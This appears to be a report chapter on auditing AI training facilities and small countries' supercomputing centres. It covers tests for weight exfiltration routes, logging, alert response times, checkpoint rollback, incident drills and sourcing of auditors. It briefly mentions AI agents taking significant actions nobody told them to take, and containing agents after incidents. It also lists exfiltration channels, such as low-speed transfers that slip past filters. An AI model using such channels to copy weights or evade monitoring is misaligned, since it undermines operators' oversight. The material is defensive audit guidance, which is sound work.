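In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. The guidance includes advice on network exits. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments where developers test models.

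The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA deals with agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take. Much of it also suits a facility's defences against theft, though it doesn't cover outside thieves or agents that outsiders have tricked. The agencies advise operators to map and restrict every channel for copying weights, send necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway, and permit only listed destinations where possible. They also warn about channels for running a model unmonitored. Someone who can use the weights on a spare server inside the hall has less need to steal them, so the auditor should check for servers that hold weights but receive no requests from the gateway.

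| Exit | What could go wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Data transfer node | Researchers can send files to any address | Send a dummy file to an unlisted address |
| Public service | An inference server can open its own connections | Try to reach an outside server without using the gateway |
| Management network | Administrators' servers have no limit on outgoing data | Send the dummy file from one of them |
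| Links between sites | Traffic continues unencrypted when an encryption device fails | Switch the device off during a maintenance window; the link should stop |
| Removable media | A server accepts any drive | Connect an unregistered drive to a spare server |
| Vendor support | Crash files contain weights from memory | Make a crash file on a server running a dummy model and search it |

Links between sites need particular attention because they may run over public infrastructure. For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data.

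NIST's catalogue asks for exfiltration tests, which check whether data can leave without permission, under control SC-7(10). It leaves the frequency to the operator. Twice a year and after each major network change seems reasonable for the example site. A safe test uses no real weights:

1. The owners of every system on the route approve the test in writing, and the auditor sets up a receiving server that nobody else can use.
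2. The auditor fills a 10-gigabyte file with random data and a distinctive marker, and gives it the same access settings as a checkpoint.
3. The auditor tries each exit, first from a tenant's account and then from an administrator's.
4. The auditor records when a safeguard blocks the file, when an alert appears and when a person acts on it. Only the people who can stop the test know about it beforehand.
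5. The auditor repeats the test with an ordinary file name and at a much lower speed, because a filter may recognise only checkpoint names or large bursts.
6. Everyone deletes their copies, and the auditor searches storage and backups for the marker.

With a 10 Mbit/s limit, a 10 GB file should take more than two hours to leave. If it arrives in eight seconds, it probably left through a 10 Gbit/s route that bypasses the limit.

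### Traffic between accelerators

Monitoring the exits is feasible partly because they carry much less data than the network inside the cluster. If each of the example site's 10,000 accelerators has a 400 Gbit/s connection to that internal network, together they can send 500 terabytes a second. Inspecting all of that traffic would take 4,000 devices that each handle a terabit a second, and any delay they added would slow the training run.

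Security software on the servers can't easily monitor the traffic either. Fast AI networks use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. Even if an inspector could see all the traffic, most of it would be long lists of numbers, so stolen weights would look much like ordinary training data.

The operator can log which machines communicate and how much data they send. If the switches record the volume on each of 10,000 connections every ten seconds, at 100 bytes per record, the logs grow by less than nine gigabytes a day. These records can reveal an inference server that suddenly receives data from the training cluster. The operator should also log each job's servers, changes to network partitions, reads of weights, uses of keys and newly connected devices. None of these logs would expose a thief who moved weights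 only between machines that normally exchange them, but the thief would still have to get the weights out of the data centre.

### Logs and alerts

To check that all access to model weights is logged, the auditor reads a dummy checkpoint by every available route, including the storage service, a restored backup and an inference server's own disk, then looks for each read in the log. The auditor should also switch off logging on a spare server and check that the monitoring team gets an alert, since an intruder might disable logging too.

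Administrators are the hardest people to monitor because they often run the logging system too. Servers should immediately send each log entry to a store that different people control, where nobody can change or delete entries before a set date. The auditor tests this by asking a storage administrator to try to delete an entry. A site with 40 staff may need an outside company to run the store.

Operators should keep logs for longer than the slowest theft they want to be able to investigate. If they delete logs after 30 days, the logs from the first 63 days of a 93-day theft will be gone by the time it ends. Records of weight reads, key use and outgoing traffic take up little space, so operators can keep them for a year.

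Detecting unusual traffic requires knowing what normal traffic looks like. ExecutiveGov, a news site on the US government, reports that CISA's lessons from two simulated attacks included building strong monitoring baselines and refining alert filters. A thief copying data at 1 Mbit/s takes about 11 gigabytes a day. If a data centre's normal outgoing traffic varies by 50 gigabytes from day to day, the total won't reveal the theft, but a daily list of new destinations for that traffic might.

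Response time should be measured from the first stolen byte until somebody closes the network exit. When CISA helped a federal agency after a break-in, it found that nobody had been reviewing alerts continuously and that the agency had never tested its response plan. At 10 Gbit/s, an alert that nobody reads until morning is useless. If the example site limits outgoing traffic to 44 Mbit/s and takes 30 minutes to respond, about 10 gigabytes could leave in that time. That is 1 per cent of the one-terabyte model but half of the smallest compressed copy, so the operator needs either a lower limit or a faster response.

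### Returning to a clean checkpoint

An intruder who can read checkpoints may also have changed them. If the intruder first got in 12 days ago, the safest course is to restart from a checkpoint saved before then. Repeating 12 days of training on all 10,000 accelerators would cost about $5.8 million. Without the daily copies, the tenant might have to start the whole run again. At least some of these copies should be in storage where even administrators can't delete them early.

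Testing the later checkpoints may be cheaper. The tenant can start from a trusted checkpoint, repeat one hour of training with the same data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This costs about $20,000 on the whole cluster. The two results may differ slightly because large parallel calculations don't always round numbers in the same order, so a small, careful change could go unnoticed.

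In a drill, the auditor names a date for an imaginary break-in and asks the team to restore the last checkpoint saved before it. The team first reinstalls the servers from approved software and checks their firmware, since a compromised server could corrupt the restored model. It then verifies the checkpoint's fingerprint, loads the checkpoint, and compares the model's error on a fixed dataset with the error recorded when the checkpoint was saved. NIST, NSA and CISA also want operators to verify and strengthen containment before they restart an agent after an incident.

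### Rehearsing a suspected theft

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an incident talk through an invented one. CISA's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies lasted four hours, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. At the example site, the auditor could run one in a morning with the operator, the tenant, the model owner, the landlord and a lawyer.

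| Time | What the auditor announces | What the group has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, 02:10 | The data transfer node has sent 40 gigabytes to an unknown address since Friday morning | Who answers the alert, and may they close the exit? |
| 02:40 | A researcher's account read a checkpoint on Friday, and the researcher isn't answering the phone | Suspend the account? Pause the training run? |
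| 04:00 | Six hours of the node's logs are missing | Which other records cover the gap? |
| 09:00 | The tenant and the model owner both ask whether their weights are safe | What can the operator tell each without exposing the other? |
| Sunday, 01:00 | Nearly 23 hours have passed since the alert | Has the operator sent any legal warning due within 24 hours? |
| Monday, 10:00 | A stranger writes to say that the weights are for sale | Who received the message, and how can the tenant check the claim? |

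Given the compression results, the group shouldn't assume that 40 gigabytes is too little to hold a trillion-weight model.

The group should close the network exit first, because training can continue on data already at the site, while pausing the run is much more expensive. Switching off a suspect server also erases its memory, which may contain evidence, so it is usually better to disconnect it from the network and copy the memory first. Saul (2026), who runs Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, advises organisations to decide beforehand what they can isolate without stopping production, and to consider the consequences of doing nothing. If the person on duty at 02:10 has to wake three managers for permission to close the exit, the auditor should report that as a finding.

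The operator may not know at first whether an outsider, an employee or an AI agent caused an incident. The US guidance covers only some agent incidents, so the operator needs one plan that works in all these cases. *AI Incident Response*, a framework from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has sections on key roles, model incidents and response playbooks that could serve as a starting point. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among the areas that need more work, so the three parties at the site should specify both in their contracts.

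The agencies also recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents. The auditor can test this by writing to the site's published security address as a stranger would and timing the reply.

The hardest question to answer may be whether anyone changed the model. SANS, a security training company, asks organisations whether they could prove that nobody had tampered with their files, or only say that they had found no evidence of tampering. The example operator could prove this only for checkpoints whose fingerprints the intruder couldn't have altered. SANS also asks whether an organisation has rehearsed two serious incidents in the same week. In a second session, the auditor could add a cooling failure on Saturday afternoon, when the people who know the cluster best have been awake since 2 a.m.

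## How small countries have audited their supercomputing centres

A full audit needs people who understand accelerators, firmware, cooling plant and management systems. A small country may have only a few such people, and some of them probably work for the centre being audited.

"Small" here means a few million people or fewer. Luxembourg has about 0.7 million, Estonia 1.4 million, Northern Ireland 1.9 million and Slovenia 2.1 million. Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom but has its own supercomputing centre. Finland and Singapore, with roughly six million each, are borderline, but they are useful because Finland has state criteria for security audits and Singapore has data centre rules that a smaller country could adopt.

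| Centre | Auditor | Criteria | Findings made public | Follow-up made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LuxProvide, Luxembourg | Third parties, not named | ISO/IEC 27001, plus technical audits | None | Audits continue regularly |
| University of Tartu, Estonia | Not named | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | None | Regular audits promised |
| CSC, Finland | Kiwa | ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | None | More services may join the certificate |
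| CSC, Finland | Nixu Certification | Katakri, the state's criteria | None | Approval renewed in 2025 |
| NI-HPC, Northern Ireland | Jisc | Jisc's own assessment, adapted | Subjects of the main advice | Talks with users, new user agreements |

Slovenia's and Singapore's national centres do not appear to have published a security audit. They may still have had one, since centres often keep such reports private.

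### Certificates in Luxembourg and Estonia

LuxProvide, which runs Luxembourg's supercomputer, MeluXina, obtained its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in December 2022, according to Luxinnovation's *Top-level security standards for Luxembourg supercomputer*. Another company, LuxConnect, provides the Tier IV building, so their relationship is much like that of the operator and the landlord at the example site.

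In LuxProvide's *Strengthening Supercomputing Security*, the company's head of security describes its safeguards. He gives more detail than most centres do, and an auditor could test many of his statements.

| LuxProvide's description | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor login applies "anywhere possible" | Ask for a list of the places where it isn't possible, and what protects them |
| Every change to the live system needs a request and a colleague's review | Take ten changes from the machine's own history and look for the matching requests |
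| The platform has no single point of failure | Switch off one component of each kind during a maintenance window |
| Each customer has sole use of its computing resources while a job runs | Try to start a second customer's job on the same server |
| Outside experts carry out technical audits | Ask which systems they tried to break into, and when |

By default, LuxProvide deletes a customer's data after the contract ends, for example a month later. An auditor could check this by searching the storage and backups for files from a customer who left two months ago. LuxProvide's security chief at the time told Luxinnovation that even if a thief got past the controls of a Tier IV data centre and stole a drive, they could never read it, because LuxProvide encrypts the data and spreads it over several disks. Encryption is good protection if the thief can't also get the key, but the Tier IV rating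 isn't evidence of protection against theft, because Tiers don't cover it. A customer worried about theft should ask for LuxConnect's own evidence on guards and doors.

The University of Tartu's centre obtained its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in May 2025. According to UT HPC (2025), the certificate covers how the centre provides, manages and supports its supercomputing, server, cloud, network and backup services. The university adds that these include a platform for analysing sensitive data, the local Rocket cluster and the use of LUMI, a much larger supercomputer in Finland. It also describes the services as fully compliant with international security standards. That is a stronger claim than the certificate supports, since ISO/IEC 27001 certification mainly shows that the centre manages the risks it has identified.

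If a researcher leaves her job in Tartu and nobody tells the Finnish centre that hosts LUMI, the supercomputer Estonia shares, her account there could stay open, like the contractor's forgotten badge at the example site. The same can happen to any small country that shares a machine abroad. To find these accounts, an auditor has to compare a list of people who have left in one country with the active accounts in the other, which requires both centres' consent.

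### Finland's state criteria

CSC, Finland's state computing centre for research, had three major external audits in spring 2025. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate now covers data-centre operations, computing platforms, two cloud services, long-term storage, the national research network and the hosting of the LUMI supercomputer, among other things.

CSC also has an approval under Katakri, which Finnish authorities use to judge whether an organisation can protect their classified information. The approval covers security management, the physical security of maintenance facilities, and certain data-centre operations in Espoo and Kajaani. CSC does not specify which data-centre operations or what level of classified information the approval covers, so a customer would need to ask. LUMI is in Kajaani, but CSC names it only in the scope of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

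Katakri has 61 requirements in three parts: management, physical security and technical security, according to SecMeter's *TSAT Katakri security assessment tool*. The requirements come from Finnish law and Finland's international obligations. An operator therefore can't skip a required lock or network barrier by rating the risk as minor, though it might under ISO/IEC 27001. CSC notes that Katakri auditors also verify how the organisation has implemented its technical security.

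The criteria suit a private AI site less well. *Information security auditing tool for authorities*, from Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, describes the aim as preventing the disclosure of classified information. A site could meet that aim and still lose a training run to a cooling failure. Model weights are not usually classified, so a private operator would first have to decide which classification level to treat them as. The ministry does allow companies to use Katakri in their other security work, and the example operator could use its physical and technical parts as a checklist.

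Katakri also did not account for the specifics of cloud computing, so Finland published separate criteria, PiTuKri (Jacob, 2019, *The first Finnish audit criteria for cloud services released*). Any small state that writes its own criteria has to keep updating them in this way, with few experts.

Finland's rules for the assessors may be easier to copy. The National Cyber Security Center's *Accredited information security inspection bodies* lists three firms that may assess against Katakri, all for the two lower levels of classified information. An assessor must handle its own information to the standard of the level above the one it assesses. This makes sense because an assessor's records of weaknesses at many sites are more valuable to an attacker than the records of any one site. Singapore will also require auditors of critical systems to reach the highest tier of a national security label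 for their own supporting systems by a set deadline, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to mandate higher cybersecurity standards for residential routers by 2027* (2026).

The Finnish list shows Kiwa, CSC's certifier, with a 2017 approval for the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, but CSC's certificate is for the 2022 edition. Kiwa may well hold a separate accreditation for the 2022 edition, since certifiers normally get theirs from a national accreditation body. A customer can check by looking for the accreditation mark on the certificate.

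### Northern Ireland's interviews

The Northern Ireland High Performance Computing Centre (NI-HPC) serves researchers in fields such as chemistry, neuroscience and food security. Queen's University Belfast and Ulster University run it together, with money from a British research council. Jisc's *Beyond certification* describes what led the centre to have its security assessed.

Queen's had done a lot to improve its security, but several supercomputing centres elsewhere had suffered break-ins and some had shut down temporarily. NI-HPC's director, David Smyth, wanted an outsider to assess the centre itself. His team searched for a suitable programme or certificate and found none. Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, then suggested its own security assessment.

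Jisc had never used that assessment on a supercomputer, and some of its usual questions did not apply. For example, supercomputing centres don't typically run anti-virus software on their machines. The centre's staff and the assessor therefore worked out which other safeguards could reduce the same risks. A centre starting today would have less to work out, because NIST's supercomputer overlay now covers some of this.

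Much of the assessment involved interviewing the people who manage and maintain the machine. The assessor had to speak to many people because an outside company ran the infrastructure while the centre handled security itself. The centre's staff spent about two days on the assessment, and the hardest part was finding times when everyone was free.

Jisc usually delivers its report about a week after an assessment. Here it gave some recommendations to the centre and others to Queen's, the host, covering management of users' identities, multi-factor login and communication with users. The centre then talked to its researchers about security rules and drew up user agreements. Vaughan Purnell, who manages research computing at Queen's, said Jisc had found the centre "in pretty good shape". He also thought that an outsider's visit made people deal with harder problems they had been putting off.

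Two days is very little for a small team. The advice on login was sensible, since the intruders of May 2020 had used stolen login keys to move between supercomputers. Splitting the recommendations between the centre and its host university also helped, because a centre usually can't change the university's identity system on its own.

The assessment is limited evidence of security, though, because interviews mostly reveal what people believe about their systems. Jisc does not mention trying a stolen key, trying to get from one user's files to another's, checking the outside company's remote connection or doing a retest. Jisc also sells the service and published the case to promote it, so a less satisfied customer might have described it differently. An assessment like this is a good first step for a centre that has never had an outside review, but technical tests should follow.

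Smyth found no suitable certificate because he wanted one that covered questions specific to supercomputers, and ISO/IEC 27001 does not. Any organisation can be certified to that standard, as Tartu and LuxProvide both are.

### Slovenia and the machines that EuroHPC owns

Slovenia's supercomputer, Vega, is at the Institute of Information Science in Maribor. The Government of Slovenia's *Supercomputer Vega makes Slovenia a global superpower in terms of computing power* (2021) describes it as part of a national project and of EuroHPC, the European partnership that buys supercomputers.

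Arctur, a private Slovenian company, publishes its certificate, which covers its work on supercomputing and cloud services for customers. A manager at SGS United Kingdom authorised the first issue, SGS's *Certificate SI25/00000013* (2025), so a firm in a small country can get certified without a domestic certifier. The third issue, SGS's *Certificate SI25/00000013* (2026), runs until April 2029 but still refers to the list of controls from March 2025. A customer should ask whether Arctur has reviewed that list since then, given how much attackers' abilities have changed.

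Vega also shows how much a small country can depend on foreign suppliers. According to TOP500's *IZUM*, the French company Eviden built the machine with AMD processors and NVIDIA accelerators. Its highest-ranked part fell from 106th in the world in June 2021 to 335th in November 2025. A lower ranking does not make a machine insecure, but suppliers eventually stop fixing the firmware of old products. An auditor should ask each of these suppliers when its fixes will end, and compare that date with when the country expects to replace the machine.

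Under EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 67/2024* (2024), EuroHPC owns the new AI supercomputers and a "hosting entity" in a member country runs them. The target is for the two to sign a hosting agreement within one month of the host learning that it has won. The governing board must approve any departure from the model agreement, so a small host that wants extra rights, such as permission to bring in its own penetration testers, should prepare the request before it bids.

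EuroHPC aims for stricter security on supercomputers that serve companies. The 2020 proposal for the EuroHPC regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)569*, defines an "industrial-grade" supercomputer as one whose requirements for security, confidentiality and data integrity are "more demanding than for a scientific use". Under the call for hosts by EuroHPC JU (2024), the host must also sign an agreement with a group of private partners before buying such a machine. An auditor can't test a comparison like "more demanding", so they need to find the actual requirements in that agreement, the hosting agreement and the purchase contract. If the three conflict, for example on who may see the logs, the host should resolve this before the auditors arrive.

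### Singapore's threat assessments and licences

Singapore has a method for assessing the physical threats to a building, called a threat, vulnerability and risk assessment. The country's financial regulator suggests such an assessment for data centres, according to Singtel's *Assessing the threat and vulnerability risk for data centres*. The regulator's guidelines are for financial institutions, but Singtel, a telecoms company that advises customers on choosing a data centre, thinks they make sense for other firms too.

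Singapore Police Force's *Requirements for Threat, Vulnerability and Risk Assessment (TVRA)* (2018) describes how to do one for a building. The person responsible for the building hires a qualified assessor, and the work goes through these steps:

1. They list the assets that the building needs to perform its role, mark them on a plan, and note how long each would take to restore.
2. The government gives them a confidential list of threats. The assessor needs security clearance to see it, and must add any threats specific to the building.
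3. The assessor turns each threat into attacks at particular places, such as a vehicle bomb at the entrance.
4. For each attack, the assessor scores how likely someone is to try it, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it would do.
5. The scores give a ranked list of risks. The report names those low enough to accept and describes what the owner will do about the rest.
6. The responsible person endorses the report and sends it to the Ministry of Home Affairs for review.

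A simple formula multiplies the three scores, though the police do not prescribe one. Here are three invented attacks on the example site, with scores from 1 to 5.

| Attack | Likely to try | Likely to succeed | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor switches off the cooling | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| A lorry rams the outdoor chillers | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| An intruder breaks into the hall at night | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 |

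If the assessor raised the intruder's chance of success from 2 to 3, perhaps because the fence alarm was off, the product would rise to 45 and the attack ranked last would move to first. The ranking is only as reliable as the reasons for each score, so the landlord should insist on seeing them.

Under the police guidance, a backup counts only if a single attack can't destroy both it and the original. This rule deserves wider use. It would rule out a second chiller beside the first, and for an attack on the scale of the drone strike in Bahrain, it might rule out a second site anywhere in a small country.

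Such an assessment does not examine accounts, firmware or model weights. The voluntary *Advisory Guidelines for Resilience and Security of Data Centres* (2025), from Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, cover more of these areas. They recommend regular internal audits of continuity plans, as well as vulnerability scans and penetration tests from the internet at regular intervals or after major changes. They also warn that an intruder in the building's control software could change the temperature.

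Singapore's Digital Infrastructure Bill, which parliament passed in October 2026, will make some requirements compulsory. The security licence will apply to data centres that serve outside customers and can supply at least 10 megawatts to computing equipment (digital ministry MDDI, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, 2026). It will also apply to cloud providers with average yearly revenue of at least S$100 million from users in Singapore. The regulator can fine a company that breaks the requirements up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of its turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher (Lee, *Major data centres, cloud providers could be fined up to $1m*, 2026).

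The ministry's examples of past failures show why the rules cover more than cyber attacks. In October 2023, a cooling failure at one data centre disrupted banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions to fail.

If the example site were in Singapore, its 13 megawatts would put the landlord's building above the threshold, but the operator's accelerators might not be covered. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) states that the data-centre requirements will not cover equipment in a rented hall that a customer owns and the data centre does not control. The operator would need its own licence as a cloud provider only if it earned enough from Singaporean users. Its maximum rental income of $175 million a year is roughly S$228 million, at about S$1.3 to the US dollar, so it would need the licence if about 44 per cent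 of that came from Singapore. An operator that rented mainly to foreign companies might need no security licence for the accelerators.

A smaller country that copies these rules should lower the thresholds. Its only supercomputer may draw far less than 10 megawatts, but the country would have no replacement for it. Singapore's ministry also plans to accept existing industry audits and certificates where possible. A country with few inspectors would benefit from doing the same, provided that someone checks what each certificate covers.

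NSCC Singapore's *Data Centre Visits* describes tours of the national supercomputers for research leaders, students and foreign partners. An auditor could join one to see what visitors can photograph or touch.

### Few people, one machine

At Finland's ratio of approved Katakri assessors to population, a country of two million would have one. If that firm also advised the centre, it would be auditing its own advice. Even without a formal conflict, the auditor and the centre's director may have studied together and expect to work together again. The centre should ask candidate auditors about past employment and family ties as well as past contracts, and disclose any remaining ties in the report.

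A small centre may have too few staff to divide sensitive tasks between people. Giving someone administrator rights should involve a request, an approval, the change itself and a later check of the log. In a team of six, with one person on leave and another off after a night shift, one administrator may do three of these steps. The auditor can count how many people handled each of the last ten new administrator accounts. Hiring more staff may be unrealistic, but somebody at the university or ministry could approve the requests, and an outside company could review the logs.

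Testing is harder when a country has only one supercomputer. A commercial cloud can move its customers to another site during a test, but a small country's researchers may have nowhere else to run their work. Auditors can limit the disruption by testing during planned maintenance. The University of Tartu's centre, for example, announced that its cluster, file systems and cooling would be unavailable from 12 to 18 January 2026. A week like that is a good time to test the backup power, the cooling alarms and the barriers between networks, as long as the auditors book it early and leave the engineers enough time for their own work.

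A foreign supplier may be the only party that can repair the machine, which weakens the centre's position when it asks the supplier for evidence. The purchase contract should therefore guarantee the centre full records of the supplier's remote connections. If the supplier refuses to let auditors into its offices, the centre can still control its own end of each connection. Another government may also send inspectors if the chips were bought under an export licence, and showing them the same inventory as the auditors saves time.

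Publishing audit results is also riskier for a small country with only one supercomputer, because readers know which site has the faults. A large cloud company can report that one of its sites had weak passwords without revealing which. This is a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired faults, but not to withhold everything. The centre can safely name the auditor, give the dates and scope of the audit, and report how many faults of each grade the auditor found and how many remain.

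### Where the auditors could come from

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign certifier | Few personal ties to the centre | May know little about accelerators or local law | A certificate that customers abroad recognise |
| Engineers from another country's centre | Know the machines | May go easy on colleagues, or share their habits | Technical review and drills |
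| Specialists shared by several centres | Gain experience at each site | Need money and rules that everyone accepts | Yearly technical tests |
| State security criteria and approved assessors | Requirements that the centre can't choose | Aim mainly at classified information | Buildings, networks and staff vetting |
| State audit office | Power to demand records, and a duty to the public | Usually few computer specialists | Whether the centre spent its money and repaired its faults |

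Foreign certifiers are the easiest to arrange. A centre should still ask who will visit, because an international company may send its nearest auditor, who could belong to the same small professional circle as the centre's staff. The team also needs a local member for interviews, because staff such as night guards are unlikely to speak freely in a foreign language.

Engineers from another supercomputing centre would spot problems that a general auditor misses, such as a fast network that any job can reach. But if two centres review each other, each has a reason to be lenient. Three or more centres can review each other in a circle, with Estonia reviewing Slovenia, Slovenia reviewing Luxembourg and Luxembourg reviewing Estonia. This reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it, because the centres also meet at conferences and bid for the same European funding. They may also all regard the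 same weak practice as normal. Before 2020, many centres trusted login keys from other centres, and their engineers might have approved the arrangement that the intruders used.

Sharing specialists looks like the best long-term answer. Suppose a technical test of one centre takes 12 days a year and a specialist can spend 150 days on such work. No small country could fill those days alone, but 12 centres could share the specialist. The specialist would also see the same firmware fault at several sites and could warn the rest. Jisc already serves universities across the United Kingdom in a somewhat similar way, and could lend Northern Ireland an assessor.

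Slovenia may have a basis for something similar at home. Arnes' *Slovenian National Research and Education Network in the World of Supercomputers* (2023) describes several independent clusters and a national consortium, SLING, founded in 2018. Estonia's centres also belong to a national network, which Tartu leads. Either network could pay for one specialist and lend that person to its members. The leading member should not manage the specialist, because it would then control its own audit.

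Sharing a specialist also concentrates risk, because one laptop could hold notes on the weaknesses of 12 national machines. Finland's rule that an assessor must protect information better than its clients do, combined with leaving each centre's notes at that centre, is a good way to address this.

State audit offices are an underrated option for auditing publicly owned centres. South Korea's audit office traced the Daejeon fire to unlicensed subcontractors, which an ordinary certification auditor would have struggled to do. A small country's audit office probably can't test firmware, but it can hire someone who can. It can also ask simple but important questions, such as whether the centre repaired the faults from its last three audits and who approved the delays. The office would usually have no mandate to audit a private site like the example one unless the state had paid for part of it.

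### A first-year plan in a country of two million

Suppose the example site is in such a country, has never had an outside audit and needs a certificate for its foreign customers. The country has one approved local assessor, who has never worked for the operator. The numbers of days below are estimates, and the main audit still takes the 25 days planned earlier, including three for the retest.

| Month | Work | Who does it | Auditor-days |
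|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agree the scope; get written audit rights from the landlord and suppliers | Operator, tenant, model owner and a lawyer | – |
| 2 | Interview staff, guards and suppliers, as Jisc did | Local assessor | 5 |
| 3 | Score the threats to the building, as in Singapore | Local security consultant, with advice from the police | 4 |
| 4–5 | Repair the obvious faults | Operator and landlord | – |
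| 6 | Main audit, with tests on the spare rack and in one maintenance window | Foreign technical team and the local assessor | 22 |
| 7–8 | Repair the major faults | Operator and landlord | – |
| 9 | Retest | The same team | 3 |
| 10 | Watch a recovery drill and review the fast network | Two engineers from a centre abroad | 4 |
| 11 | ISO/IEC 27001 audit | Accredited certifier | 8.5 |
| 12 | Publish a summary and plan the second year | All three parties | – |

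These 46.5 days would cost $93,000 at the earlier rate of $2,000 a day. Travel would add $15,000, bringing the total to $108,000, which is the revenue the accelerators bring in over about five and a half hours. Pausing them for the tests would cost another $40,000.

The interviews come first because they are cheap and need little preparation. If they show that administrators can log in with only a password, the operator should fix this at once rather than pay a foreign team to find it four months later. The threat assessment comes before the main audit so that the team knows which doors and plant rooms to test.

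The local assessor appears twice because somebody has to read contracts in the local language, talk to the guards and be available when a fault needs checking in August. The foreign team should choose the samples and grade the findings, to keep the local assessor from going easy on the operator. The visiting engineers in month 10 should not work for a competitor of the tenant or the model owner, and they don't need access to real weights.

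The operator should book the maintenance window in the first month, because the foreign team, the landlord's engineers and the tenant's training schedule all have to fit around it. It should also agree on a stand-in for each key person. In a team of 40, the one engineer who understands the subnet manager may be ill that week, and the audit might then have to skip the fast network, which is one of the main reasons for bringing in specialists.

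A summary for the public could read:

Between June and September, an outside team audited the hall, its cooling and power, the computing equipment and the management network against Security Level 3. The team found one critical, six major and 14 minor faults. The operator has repaired the critical fault and five of the major ones, and will repair the last major fault by March. The team has retested the completed repairs. The audit did not cover the tenant's offices or resistance to state attackers.

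If the operator can't afford the whole plan, it should postpone the certificate before it cuts the technical tests, unless a customer's contract requires it to be certified. It could also replace the threat assessment with a one-day walk round the site with the landlord and a police adviser. It should keep the retest, because the country has so few auditors that the next outside visit may be a year away.
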